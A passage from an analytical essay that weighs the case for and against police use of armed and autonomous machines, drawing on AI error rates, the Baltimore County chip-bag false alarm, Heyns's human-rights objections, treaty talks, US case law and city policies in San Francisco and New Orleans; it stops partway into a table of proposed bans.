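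Smith also has a large commercial interest in the subject. Axon is to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). That interest is a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

His book records an objection from Scott Greenwood, a civil-rights lawyer who led the Ohio branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). After a series of police shootings in Cincinnati, Greenwood doubted that a force that already used too much violence "should be trusted to use yet one more weapon". Smith thought the same violence was a reason to supply Tasers. Greenwood studied the research, volunteered to be shocked and eventually approved a trial, so evidence about the weapon could change his mind even though he distrusted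 the police.

### The comparison this view needs

Let *h* be the number of wrongful deaths per encounter when officers respond, and *a* the number when the machine responds to encounters of the same kind. If *a* is less than *h*, the machine makes each encounter safer and saves *h* − *a* lives per encounter.

A city with worse officers might gain more from the machine. Suppose the machine wrongly kills one person in every 20,000 encounters. If officers wrongly kill one person in every 1,000, replacing them saves 19 lives over 20,000 encounters. If they wrongly kill one in every 10,000, replacing them saves only one. The gain depends on how officers behave, not on how much people trust them, so a city with a careful but distrusted force would gain very little.

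The calculation also assumes that *a* is the same in both cities. But *a* has to include deaths from misuse, as the earlier formula did, and a manufacturer's accuracy tests measure only errors in authorised use. If the officers in the worse city would also misuse the machine, *a* rises along with *h*, and the expected gain may disappear. Letting software decide could help if it stopped an angry operator from firing, but someone in the same police force would still choose the settings.

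The condition "of the same kind" is also hard to meet. If police send the machine only to sieges where they have already evacuated the building, it will compare well with officers who answer every call about a man with a gun. A fair comparison must also count the people whom officers would have saved and the machine did not, because a machine that never fires has an *a* of zero but may let a gunman kill his hostages.

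There is no reliable figure for *a*, because no police force has openly used an autonomous machine to kill. The figure for *h* is also uncertain, because journalists and researchers count police killings, but it is much harder to establish how many were wrongful or how many similar encounters ended without a shot. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* states that gun deaths between police and the public in the United States, which the company wants to halve by 2033, fell nearly 10% from their peak in 2025. This drop may not reflect a change in *h*, because the total can also fall when there are fewer dangerous encounters, and Axon says it is too early to claim that its products caused the change.

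Testing before use is an advantage of machines, since nobody can put an officer through the same confrontation thousands of times. But ruling out rare errors takes many trials. By a standard statistical rule, if a machine makes no fatal mistake in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that it is safer than officers who wrongly kill one person in 10,000 encounters, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a fatal mistake. The trials would have to resemble real encounters, and a major software update could require repeating them.

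### How well machines recognise threats

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares software with police officers at judging whether a moving person is about to use a weapon. The closest recent evidence concerns simpler visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When credit required answering all four variants correctly four times each, those five averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

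Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most often the models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, which is a bad sign for software that has to interpret a hand behind a car door. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with mathematical and rule-following tasks. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on those tasks but by only three on vision.

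These results weaken the argument that a machine can safely wait. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, so asking it the same question about the same picture again hardly ever corrected a mistake. A second model might not catch the first one's error either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question. Waiting might still help if the machine moved and got a better view.

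People also made mistakes. They answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models got wrong and most people got right, and they did not test how consistent people were, so the comparison does not show which is better. The models were also general-purpose systems working from still images, not specialised weapon detectors, so their error rates do not apply to an armed drone. But a high average score can hide particular scenes that a model gets wrong every time, and that probably applies to drones too. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

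Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms if real threats were rare. Suppose ten people out of 10,000 are about to attack someone, and the detector recognises 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and 100 harmless people. As with facial recognition, a stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more real threats.

### The school alarm in Baltimore County

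A false alarm at an American school shows what can happen when people act on such a system's alerts. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns, flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of Doritos. The Baltimore Banner reported that police officers arrived and pointed their weapons at him. The times in this table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

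| Time | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sent an alert | The machine raised a false alarm |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it | Nothing |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | The principal had missed the cancellation |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived | Police were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

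Human review corrected the machine's error within about two minutes, but people then acted on the original alert. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, which could have made it easy to overlook the cancellation text. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person, but it could not produce attendance records.

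The machine's part in the failure is less clear. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag, and found no bias on the grounds that the software does not use race. Allen's grandfather still believes racial bias played a part. Software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, so only comparing error rates across groups could settle the question.

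Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to call the police. Some of the others may not have been errors, since a camera might detect a real but harmless object. A school can also tolerate many false alarms if people review them. An autonomous weapon that fired on the first alert would have fired before anyone cancelled the alert. But the immediate danger to Allen came from armed officers who believed he might have a gun. An unarmed robot could have gone up to him and looked at the bag.

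### Would police use force more often?

Even an accurate machine might lead to more deaths if police used it where they would otherwise have waited. Seth Stoughton, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, described such a case after the Dallas bombing, in remarks that appear in HotAir's *The advent of police killer robots* (2016). A suspect has fired shots but is not firing now, and every officer is safely behind cover. Police would probably not start a gun battle, but commanders might be quicker to send in a robot. However, The Week's *Why police robots shoot to kill* introduced Stoughton as defending police use of deadly robots.

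Ryan Calo, the legal scholar who warned against routine use after Dallas, is also concerned about less-lethal weapons. In Truthdig's *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing*, he argues that police already overuse Tasers because they expect the target to survive, and that operating one through a robot distances them further from that person. The ACLU adds that remote operators are more likely to misread a scene because they lack the full sense of it that an officer has in person. An operator might therefore use force more readily and choose the wrong target more often.

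In Stoughton's example, the machine should be compared with officers who wait rather than officers who shoot. Suppose officers storm 100 buildings a year and wrongly kill someone in four of them. A machine halves that rate to two in every 100, but police send it into 300 buildings, including 200 they would previously have surrounded until the suspect came out. Wrongful deaths rise from four to six. If the extra 200 buildings were easier to handle than the original 100, the machine's rate per encounter would look even better, but more people would still die than before.

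Smith rejects a similar objection about war, that non-lethal weapons make conflict more likely. He writes that the idea makes no sense to him and that no study supports it. Calo and Stoughton are also making predictions, and the closest test is what happened when police got Tasers. Kristian allows that the effect could go either way, since an officer who is not in danger has less reason to escalate.

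Supporters of the machine can reply that removing the danger to officers also removes the usual justification for shooting. Joh says that American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done, and allow generously for fear and split-second decisions. Because a machine feels no fear, she asks whether the law should let it use force in fewer circumstances. She adds that a robot should not be allowed to defend itself against a human attacker at all if the law treats it merely as property. Yana Welinder made a related argument in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*. In 2014, police in Albuquerque used a robot to release chemical munitions in a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he surrendered.

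The reply is convincing about how police ought to act, but it does not show that they will act that way. Stoughton doubted that existing rules would allow the robot attack in his example, yet he thought commanders might still be tempted by it. For police to act as the reply recommends, courts would have to stop making the same allowance for a remote operator as for a frightened officer, and police forces would have to follow the stricter rule.

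If the reply succeeds, it also weakens the case for giving the machine a lethal weapon. An unarmed robot could have questioned Castile or inspected the bag of Doritos. Lethal force would remain justified mainly when somebody was about to kill another person, and then the machine could not safely wait. It would have to recognise the attacker quickly, perhaps in a crowd and from a partly blocked view, and the evidence for its accuracy is weakest in these conditions.

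## The view that no police force should delegate killing

Some opponents of autonomous machines think no machine should decide to kill a person, however good the police force that owns it. They would still object if software became more reliable than any officer at recognising an attacker in a crowd, which may happen one day. On their view, *R*, the highest risk that would be justified, stays at zero whatever the value of *T*, the trustworthiness of the force.

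Christof Heyns, the lawyer who drew together the international standard on police force, concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that weapons without "meaningful human control" should have no role in law enforcement. He acknowledged that the term needed a clearer definition, but he meant at least that a human decides on each use of force against a person. The article grew out of a talk he gave to diplomats in Geneva in May 2014. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of UN work by Heyns and his predecessor Philip Alston, reprints that talk and two later ones.

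### Heyns's four objections

The first objection rests on the duty of police officers to protect the public, which Heyns thought they generally need to be on the spot to do. A remotely operated machine removes the officer from the scene. An autonomous machine also removes the officer from the decision, so nobody with a duty to protect the public is attending to the person in front of the weapon. This supports caution more than a ban, because if a drone can reach a shooting in one minute and the nearest officer needs ten, the duty to protect may favour sending the drone.

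Heyns also argued that police must make a judgement about each individual. They may use lethal force only against someone who poses an imminent threat, so they often have to work out whether a person who looks dangerous really intends to attack. He found it very difficult to imagine a machine doing this with enough certainty. He also suggested that killing by machine may be arbitrary by its nature, because human rights law rests on an unstated assumption that a human will make the final decision. He saw the same assumption in administrative law, under which officials must hear the people affected by their decisions and apply their minds to the case. Since nobody can appeal against a shot once it has been fired, he reasoned that the person facing the weapon must at least be able to appeal to the humanity of whoever controls it.

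The bolder claim is hard to prove. The people who drafted the main human rights texts in the 1940s and 1960s had no reason to mention machines. Their silence could mean that they considered a human decision essential, or merely that the question never came up.

The argument from dignity concerns the machine's intended target, even if the shooting would otherwise be lawful. Heyns thought campaigners had focused too much on innocent bystanders. He objected that an autonomous machine treats its target as an object, and that its programmers decide in advance whether to kill, based on hypothetical cases, when no emergency forces them to. A machine also leaves no room for mercy or a last-minute change of mind. He compared this with life imprisonment without parole, which many legal systems reject as cruel because it takes away hope.

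He also cited a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court against a law that let the defence minister authorise the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. The court found that this would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board, even if it saved lives on the ground, but it saw no such violation in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. A human minister would have given the order in both cases, so the ruling has little bearing on Heyns's question of whether a machine may give it.

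The last objection is that nobody may be responsible for the death. Heyns called control and accountability "two sides of the same coin", because people cannot fairly be held accountable for what they did not control. Under human rights law, a failure to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing is itself a violation of the right to life. So even if a machine made fewer mistakes than officers, each unlawful killing could involve a second violation if nobody was held accountable for it. Heyns also expected political leaders to find it easier to order the use of force if they could later blame the machine.

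Heyns reached his conclusion slowly. In 2013 he asked only for a moratorium. In 2014 he could see no "quick and easy answer" to what should be done if autonomous weapons saved lives at the cost of dignity. By 2015 he had decided that any lives such weapons saved were "a benefit we have to do without", and in 2016 he called for a ban in both war and policing.

### Why the rules resist programming

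In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016), a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, treated the subject as a problem for engineers. He used the term "deadly design problem" for the question of how to design a robot's interactions with people when it might kill them. He allowed that a robot might learn to recognise gestures such as raised hands, but other parts of the rules on police force are subtler. He asked researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force and to consider laws against them.

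Words like "imminent" and "proportionate" name what an officer should consider without setting a threshold, but a programmer has to choose a number. Suppose a robot fires whenever it puts the chance of an attack at 90% or more. Even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated, up to one in ten of the people it shoots will have been harmless. A legislature would struggle to write that figure into a statute. But officers also act on uncertain beliefs, and some of the people they shoot turn out to be harmless. Programming a robot makes the threshold explicit, which is uncomfortable but could let a court or a city council debate it before anyone is killed.

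Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, gives examples of behavior a machine would have to interpret. Peaceful protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point. Someone who throws a punch may have started the fight or be defending himself. A robot might mistake people's anxiety about facing a machine for a threat.

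The same publication doubts that a machine could talk someone into surrendering, and considers it unlikely that one able to do so could be built. That forecast looks less reliable now that AI systems converse fluently, since a police force could install one in a robot. It is unclear whether a frightened man would put down his gun when a robot asked him to.

Objections based on machines' mistakes get weaker as machines improve. Rosert and Sauer make this point about war in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. If the objection is that a weapon cannot tell fighters from civilians, the weapon becomes acceptable once people believe it can. They therefore want campaigners to put dignity first. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons on the battlefield even if the weapons follow the rules better than soldiers do. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on autonomous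 police machines also needs an argument that does not depend on how well the machines perform.

### Which objections apply to every police force?

Human Rights Watch lists six rights and principles that autonomous weapons would infringe. Even an admirable police force could address only some of these problems.

| Right or principle | Objection | Could a better police force answer it? |
|---|---|---|
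| Life | The machine cannot judge whether force is necessary, proportionate and a last resort | Mostly not, since this depends on the machine |
| Dignity | The machine reduces people to data points | No |
| Peaceful assembly | The machine misreads protesters, and fear of it keeps people at home | Partly, by keeping it away from protests |
| Non-discrimination | Biased data and design make errors more likely for some groups | Partly, by testing for bias and acting on the results |
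| Privacy | Developing and training the machine would probably require mass surveillance | Largely, by refusing machines developed that way |
| Remedy | Victims may find nobody to prosecute or sue | Largely, if the law makes somebody answerable |

The objection from dignity and the claim that a human must judge each case both apply to every police force. If either is sound, supervision and good motives cannot make an autonomous machine acceptable.

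Unlike the others, the last four objections are stronger or weaker depending on who has the machine. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons could frighten protesters "especially in the hands of abusive governments", which implies that the danger is smaller in other hands. Heyns similarly worried that manufacturers would sell these weapons to states that would give them to unaccountable officers. The risk of discrimination, which Asaro discusses in a companion paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, also depends partly on the institution. A force that publishes its error rates for each group and stops using the machine when they diverge is less likely to discriminate than one that never checks.

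In this respect, opponents of delegation partly concede that the institution sets the risk. Human Rights Watch would resist this, since it calls many of its concerns "intrinsic and immutable" and notes that people, unlike machines, can uphold others' rights and face the consequences when they do not. Concerns about dignity may be intrinsic and immutable, but it is hard to see why a machine's training data must always come from mass surveillance.

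The absolute view could still be right despite this concession, because one sound argument would be enough to support it. But the concession means that a long list of infringed rights is less persuasive than it looks. If the arguments from dignity and individual judgement fail, the remaining objections support denying the machine to bad police forces and setting strict conditions for good ones, which is roughly what the permissive side already proposes.

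### Would the people in danger care who decides?

A hostage may care much more about getting out alive than about whether a person or a program decides to shoot the gunman. Suppose that the gunmen are killed in all of 100 sieges, but 12 hostages die when officers make every decision and seven die when an autonomous machine makes them. A ban on the machine would then mean that five more hostages die so that a human can make the decision to kill the gunmen, which would be hard to explain to the hostages' families.

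Heyns anticipated the objection and warned against a "numbers game". He argued that if saving more lives always justified killing, doctors could kill one person to give their organs to several others. The comparison is weak because the organ donor threatens nobody, whereas police may lawfully kill a gunman who is about to shoot a hostage. The person most like the donor is the innocent man whom the machine mistakes for the gunman. He is terribly wronged, but he also had the most to gain from leaving the decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes, the officer or the machine.

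Heyns's opponents can also question how much deliberation a human decision contains. A frightened officer who fires within half a second has hardly considered the worth of the person in front of him. Human discretion also allows officers to act out of spite as well as mercy. Sharkey (2018) reviews several accounts of human dignity, and the choice among them matters here. If dignity requires somebody to actually weigh the decision, many police shootings already fail the test. If it requires only that a human could have held back, those shootings pass, but the requirement protects the target much less than Heyns's language suggests.

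His better answer concerns long-term effects. In his last report to the UN General Assembly, in 2016, Heyns complained that debates about autonomous weapons dwelt on isolated cases, when the real decision was whether to accept killing by machine as standard practice. He thought that step was probably irreversible. A society might reasonably give up some lives to avoid it, as it does when it refuses to let police torture suspects. But this argument depends on a prediction about how the practice would affect people's regard for one another, and nobody has evidence about that yet. Heyns also never gave a number for how many lives would be too many to give up, and perhaps could not have.

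### Who answers for the death?

A more practical reply to the argument about responsibility is that legislators can decide who is responsible. A statute could make the city compensate every family without proof of fault. It could require a named commander to authorise each deployment, and make it a crime to deploy the machine recklessly. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, Asaro himself calls for policies that manage the harms of autonomous systems "in a just way", although he would start by prohibiting automated decisions about lethal force.

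Human Rights Watch doubts that the law can close the gap completely. An operator can hardly be guilty of a killing that nobody could foresee, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing the programmers. This is a serious difficulty for criminal law, because punishing a commander who took every reasonable precaution would make her a scapegoat, but if nobody is punished, the victim's family receives only money and an explanation.

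Families can already be left with nobody to prosecute when an officer kills by honest and reasonable mistake, because that may not be a crime. Heyns accepted that a reasonable mistake in war brings no legal responsibility, but he thought the person who made it keeps a moral responsibility, at least to prevent it from happening again. He asked on whose conscience a death caused by an autonomous machine would lie. A statute can't settle that, but it can require somebody to investigate, pay compensation and change the software. Enforcement depends on the institution, so the legal part of the responsibility argument is also an objection that a better police force could answer.

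### How much the view rules out

The prohibition is narrower than a ban on armed police machines. Heyns described police snipers who must all fire at the same instant to rescue hostages. Each sniper aims at a particular hostage-taker, and a computer fires all the rifles once every sniper has a clear shot. People have chosen each target moments earlier, and Heyns considered this a legitimate use of automation. His example at the other extreme was machines that determine when to fire into a moving crowd without human input, even with less-lethal weapons.

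In a harder, intermediate case, a commander identifies a hostage-taker and orders a machine to shoot him as soon as its facial recognition finds him at a window, because a human would be too slow. The machine is not autonomous in the strict sense, because a human has made a decision about this particular person. But if the man comes to the window 40 minutes later to surrender, the decision is out of date and only the machine can detect that. Heyns wanted someone to ask "in real time" whether any alternative remained, and he thought the delay between switching a machine on and its use of force was relevant. By that standard, the commander's order might remain valid for a few seconds but not for an hour.

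Remotely operated machines raise fewer problems of responsibility. An expert quoted by the Future of Life Institute after the Dallas bombing thought legal liability was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb by hand. Supporters of armed drones can also argue that a drone fits police ethics if an officer controls it and uses it only to protect people. The duty to protect is still a reason not to use force from a distance, but Heyns did not think it was decisive. He thought a state that used an autonomous weapon should have to show why it had not used a human being, or perhaps a remotely controlled system, instead.

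He did not think human control was enough. He held that a machine under human control must also choose targets at least as accurately as people do without one, and probably more accurately, because better technology gives the police more control and therefore more responsibility.

Someone can therefore reject autonomous machines for every police force and still think that only trustworthy forces should use remotely operated ones. Whether the objection to autonomous machines also applies to human-approved ones depends on whether the approval is a real decision, and the police force decides how much time, training and information operators get.

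### Where the treaty talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary ones. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

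The convention works by consensus, so a few countries could prevent a stronger outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Countries that wanted binding rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward.

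Even a binding instrument from these talks would probably not cover ordinary policing. Stanciuc reports that the final decision places the future instrument under international humanitarian law, which applies to armed conflict. Heyns told the same forum in 2015 that it "does not have a mandate over law enforcement", and warned that police use would go unaddressed unless human rights bodies took it up. Brehm similarly cautions that people tend to think of autonomous weapons as weapons of war, although humanitarian law would never be the only law that applies to them.

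A ban on autonomous weapons in war might still influence police. Heyns observed that weapons which are illegal in war are usually illegal in law enforcement too. Tear gas is one exception, since police may use it on crowds but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. A legal instrument that allowed some autonomous weapons in war might make it easier for manufacturers to develop them and later offer them to police.

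Human Rights Watch wants a different treaty, negotiated in a forum that decides by voting. The treaty would apply in peacetime as well as war, require meaningful human control over every "use of force", and ban autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but a country can support one without wanting it to apply to its own police.

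The clearest statement about police comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2020 the committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Its 2019 position on other situations was less strict. It recommended that states not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they establish that such use respects the right to life. The committee's interpretations carry authority, but they are not treaties, and a police force could still argue under the 2019 wording that its machine meets the condition.

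## The view that binding rules matter more than trust

An international treaty may never cover ordinary policing, so most limits on armed police machines will have to come from legislatures, city councils and courts. Some lawyers and campaigners think these limits matter more than whether the police deserve trust. In their view, a city may expose people to the risk of an armed machine only if elected representatives have authorised it in public, and only within limits that someone outside the police can enforce.

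### Why good police might still need limits

The idea dates back at least to the 1740s, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that people who design a government should suppose every man to be a knave. He wanted institutions that would work even if everyone were a knave, though he did not believe that everyone was. Applied to armed drones, the argument concerns the actual risk, *r*. Nobody can be sure how a police force will behave in ten years, so a limit that restrains bad officers is safer than relying on a judgement that the present ones are good.

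The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Residents are in a somewhat similar position if their police may use an armed drone however they see fit, even if the police never misuse it. But Pettit's argument can't show how much danger is acceptable once the police are under control, so anyone who relies on it needs another standard for that.

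In *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), the American legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari think it makes little sense to judge police robots in general, because police might use them to find a missing child or to attack someone. They distinguish between harm from malfunctions, harm from robots working as intended, and harm from people behaving differently around robots. Better engineering mostly reduces malfunctions, and it does not stop police from flying a reliable armed drone over a protest.

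Isaacs and his co-authors are unsure whether remote operators would use more force. Each officer may feel less responsible when several decide together, but a group in a quiet control room may be calmer than one frightened officer at the scene. Until the effect is known, someone must still decide what the police may try, and there is a question of who that should be. The *Accountability* framework from the Policing Project, a New York University centre that Friedman founded, leaves the decision to regulation that specifies each permitted use rather than to individual discretion.

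When it considered the Dallas bombing in 2016, the ACLU set different limits for different types of machine. It supported a complete ban on armed police drones, which it thought police were especially likely to overuse. It accepted that police might be right to kill with a remotely operated ground robot, but only in extraordinary situations with a truly imminent threat to life. It treated force by fully autonomous robots as a separate issue that the country was "far from ready to contemplate". These limits are the same whatever a police force's record, which makes them easier to check but also means that a careful force may not have an armed drone even if it would save lives with one.

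### What American courts would ask

The United States Constitution limits when police may kill, but the limits depend little on the weapon. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Memphis officer who had shot an unarmed 15-year-old running away from a burglary. The court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), it held that courts should judge force by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without hindsight.

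In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police shooting must consider all the circumstances, including what led up to it. A Texas officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations, jumped onto the door sill as the car began to move, and shot him. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds or so before the shots.

A court would ask the same questions about a bullet fired by a robot. The ACLU wrote that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot, a gun or a fist, unless the weapon is unusually cruel or so unreliable that it endangers bystanders. *Barnes* may still affect cases involving robots, because a court can now examine why commanders sent an armed robot into a house they had already surrounded. But the justices did not decide how to treat officers who create the danger themselves.

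An autonomous machine would probably not escape constitutional review just because no officer pulled a trigger. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police had "seized" a driver who died when he crashed into a lorry they had placed across the road, because they had put it there to stop him. Police who send out an autonomous machine to stop someone would also be choosing the means deliberately. But a court may struggle to apply the test of a reasonable officer on the scene when no officer was there and none chose the target.

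Supporters of binding rules complain more convincingly that courts usually apply these tests after somebody has been hurt, and rule on that use of force rather than on whether the city should have bought the machine. Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and there may be no such case when a family first sues over a new kind of machine.

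### The federal rule on armed drones

One federal law, passed by Congress in 2018, prohibits anyone from operating a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a civil fine of up to $25,000 for each violation. Matthew Guariglia, the EFF analyst who has called for a ban on armed police drones and robots, said in 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that he did not see how police could legally arm them.

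But the prohibition has large gaps. It covers only aircraft, so it would not have stopped the Dallas police, whose robot drove to its target. A dangerous weapon is one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so a manufacturer could argue that pepper spray does not qualify. The FAA can also grant permission without a new vote in Congress.

The agency's record on other drone rules shows that an exception can become routine within a year. The agency approved 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder programmes between 2018 and April 2025, then sped up the process and approved more than that in the next ten months, according to an article in Techdirt's *surveillance drones* collection. Those waivers concern how drones fly, not weapons.

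### San Francisco changes its mind

A California law, AB 481, requires a police force to get an ordinance from its local elected body before it buys or uses military equipment in 14 categories, including robots and armoured vehicles. The force must also report on the equipment every year, and the elected body can then decline to renew its approval.

The law required San Francisco's police to state in writing how they might use robots they already owned. Government Fleet reported that the policy they proposed in 2022 would have let them use ground robots to kill when somebody's life was in imminent danger and officers could not subdue the threat by other means. The policy's wording was close to the international standard that Heyns described. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy on 29 November by eight votes to three.

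In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott called the vote "a testament to the confidence" of the city in his officers. People who put rules before trust think this misunderstands what authorisation is for, because the limits should hold even if that confidence proves misplaced.

Opponents held a rally at City Hall, and 44 local organisations signed EFF's letter against the policy. Mission Local reported that on 6 December the supervisors voted, again by eight to three, to send the section on robots back to a committee and to ban lethal force by robots in the meantime. They passed the rest of the policy unanimously, which is probably why Fortune (2022) described the ban itself as unanimous.

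Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who switched, said he worried about the precedent for cities with a weaker commitment to police accountability. Two who did not switch, Rafael Mandelman and Matt Dorsey, said nothing had changed since the first vote. This is a problem for the view that democratic authorisation *makes* a risk acceptable. The robots, the officers and the proposed wording were the same on both days, so it is hard to believe that a risk acceptable in November became unacceptable a week later.

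Authorisation is best understood as giving a city the right to decide, without guaranteeing that it decides well. San Francisco's first vote may have been defective, as campaigners wrote in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* that there were questions about whether it had met the state's transparency requirements. But even a flawless vote can approve a bad policy. Authorisation is therefore necessary for a risk to be acceptable, but people still have to argue about the risk itself.

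The temporary ban has lasted. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* now states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This rule applies to ground robots and does not rule out less-lethal force. The department's draft order on flying drones, *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), would go further and forbid their use "as a force option" of any kind, but it was still a proposal in September 2026.

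Guariglia saw an advantage in the ban even though it was temporary. He told San Francisco Bay View (*SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*, 2022) that any later compromise would have to be much more restrictive than the original policy, because negotiations with supporters of armed robots would now start from a ban.

### A draft manual in New Orleans

The New Orleans police wrote their own rule on arming drones. Their February 2024 drone manual banned all weapons. In April 2026 a police captain assured the city council that drones in the French Quarter, the historic centre, were not armed. But a new version of the manual, dated 21 June, allowed weapons with written approval from the superintendent, who runs the department. Three days later the council voted four to three to pay for more drones there, after police said that these would not be armed either.

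The activist group Eye on Surveillance noticed the new wording and began calling council members, according to 404 Media. The manual disappeared from the police website on 30 June, and a version dated 1 July again prohibited weapons. The department said that it would not arm drones and that the June manual was an early draft. It did not explain how or why the draft had appeared online.

The department may have published the wrong file. Even so, it was able to add and remove the permission without asking the council, and the captain's assurance in April, however honest, did not bind anybody. Residents also had reason to want more than an assurance, since the department had secretly worked with a private facial recognition network for two years. In San Francisco, by contrast, police who want to kill with robots have to persuade a majority of the supervisors in public.

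### What company promises are worth

Where the law doesn't address armed machines, a manufacturer can still refuse to supply them. EFF noted in June 2022 that Axon's ethics advisory board had voted against the company's Taser drone. Axon announced the drone anyway. It paused the project after heavy criticism, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned, including Friedman and Ryan Calo. The board had no power to stop the company, so resigning was its members' main means of pressure.

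A pause is also easy to end. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon made clear it was still considering the idea, and that it later bought a company whose drones can carry a device that fires five bursts of sound at 165 decibels (a handgun produces about 140).

Skydio promised in 2020 that "we will not put weapons on our drones". The wording covered only the company's actions, not its customers'. When its chief executive, Adam Bry, was asked in June 2026 about the military arming Skydio's drones, he said the decision should belong to "the folks who're putting their lives on the line". Applied to policing, the same reasoning would leave the decision to officers. Supporters of binding rules would give it to the people who live where the drones are used, rather than to Skydio or the officers.

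Some companies make stronger commitments. The ACLU of Florida reports that Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of any who do, but that a rival, Ghost Robotics, has built a robot that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military. One company's restraint therefore does not keep armed robots off the market. Police can also arm a robot without a willing supplier, as the Dallas police did when they attached explosives to a robot meant for bomb disposal.

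By contrast, the company Campus Guardian Angel planned to trial its drones in schools in autumn 2026. EFF objected that online demonstrations mostly showed the drones crashing into stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shot at a drone might hit people fleeing behind it. The trials could show how often the drones launch by mistake, but they are unlikely to show whether the drones stop attackers, because school shootings are rare enough that a few schools could run the system for years without one.

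### What the proposed bans would cover

Some states already have the kind of law that Guariglia said in November did not exist. By 2017, seven states, including Maine, Oregon and Virginia, had banned police from using armed drones, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. But these bans do not necessarily cover ground robots, and most states have no such ban.

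In June 2026 EFF set out what it considers adequate rules, which go further than most measures. They would bar both drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, whether by bullets, Tasers, pepper spray or ramming, and would keep governments from buying armed machines.

| Measure | Does it bind police? | Which machines? | Does it ban less-lethal weapons? | Outcome |
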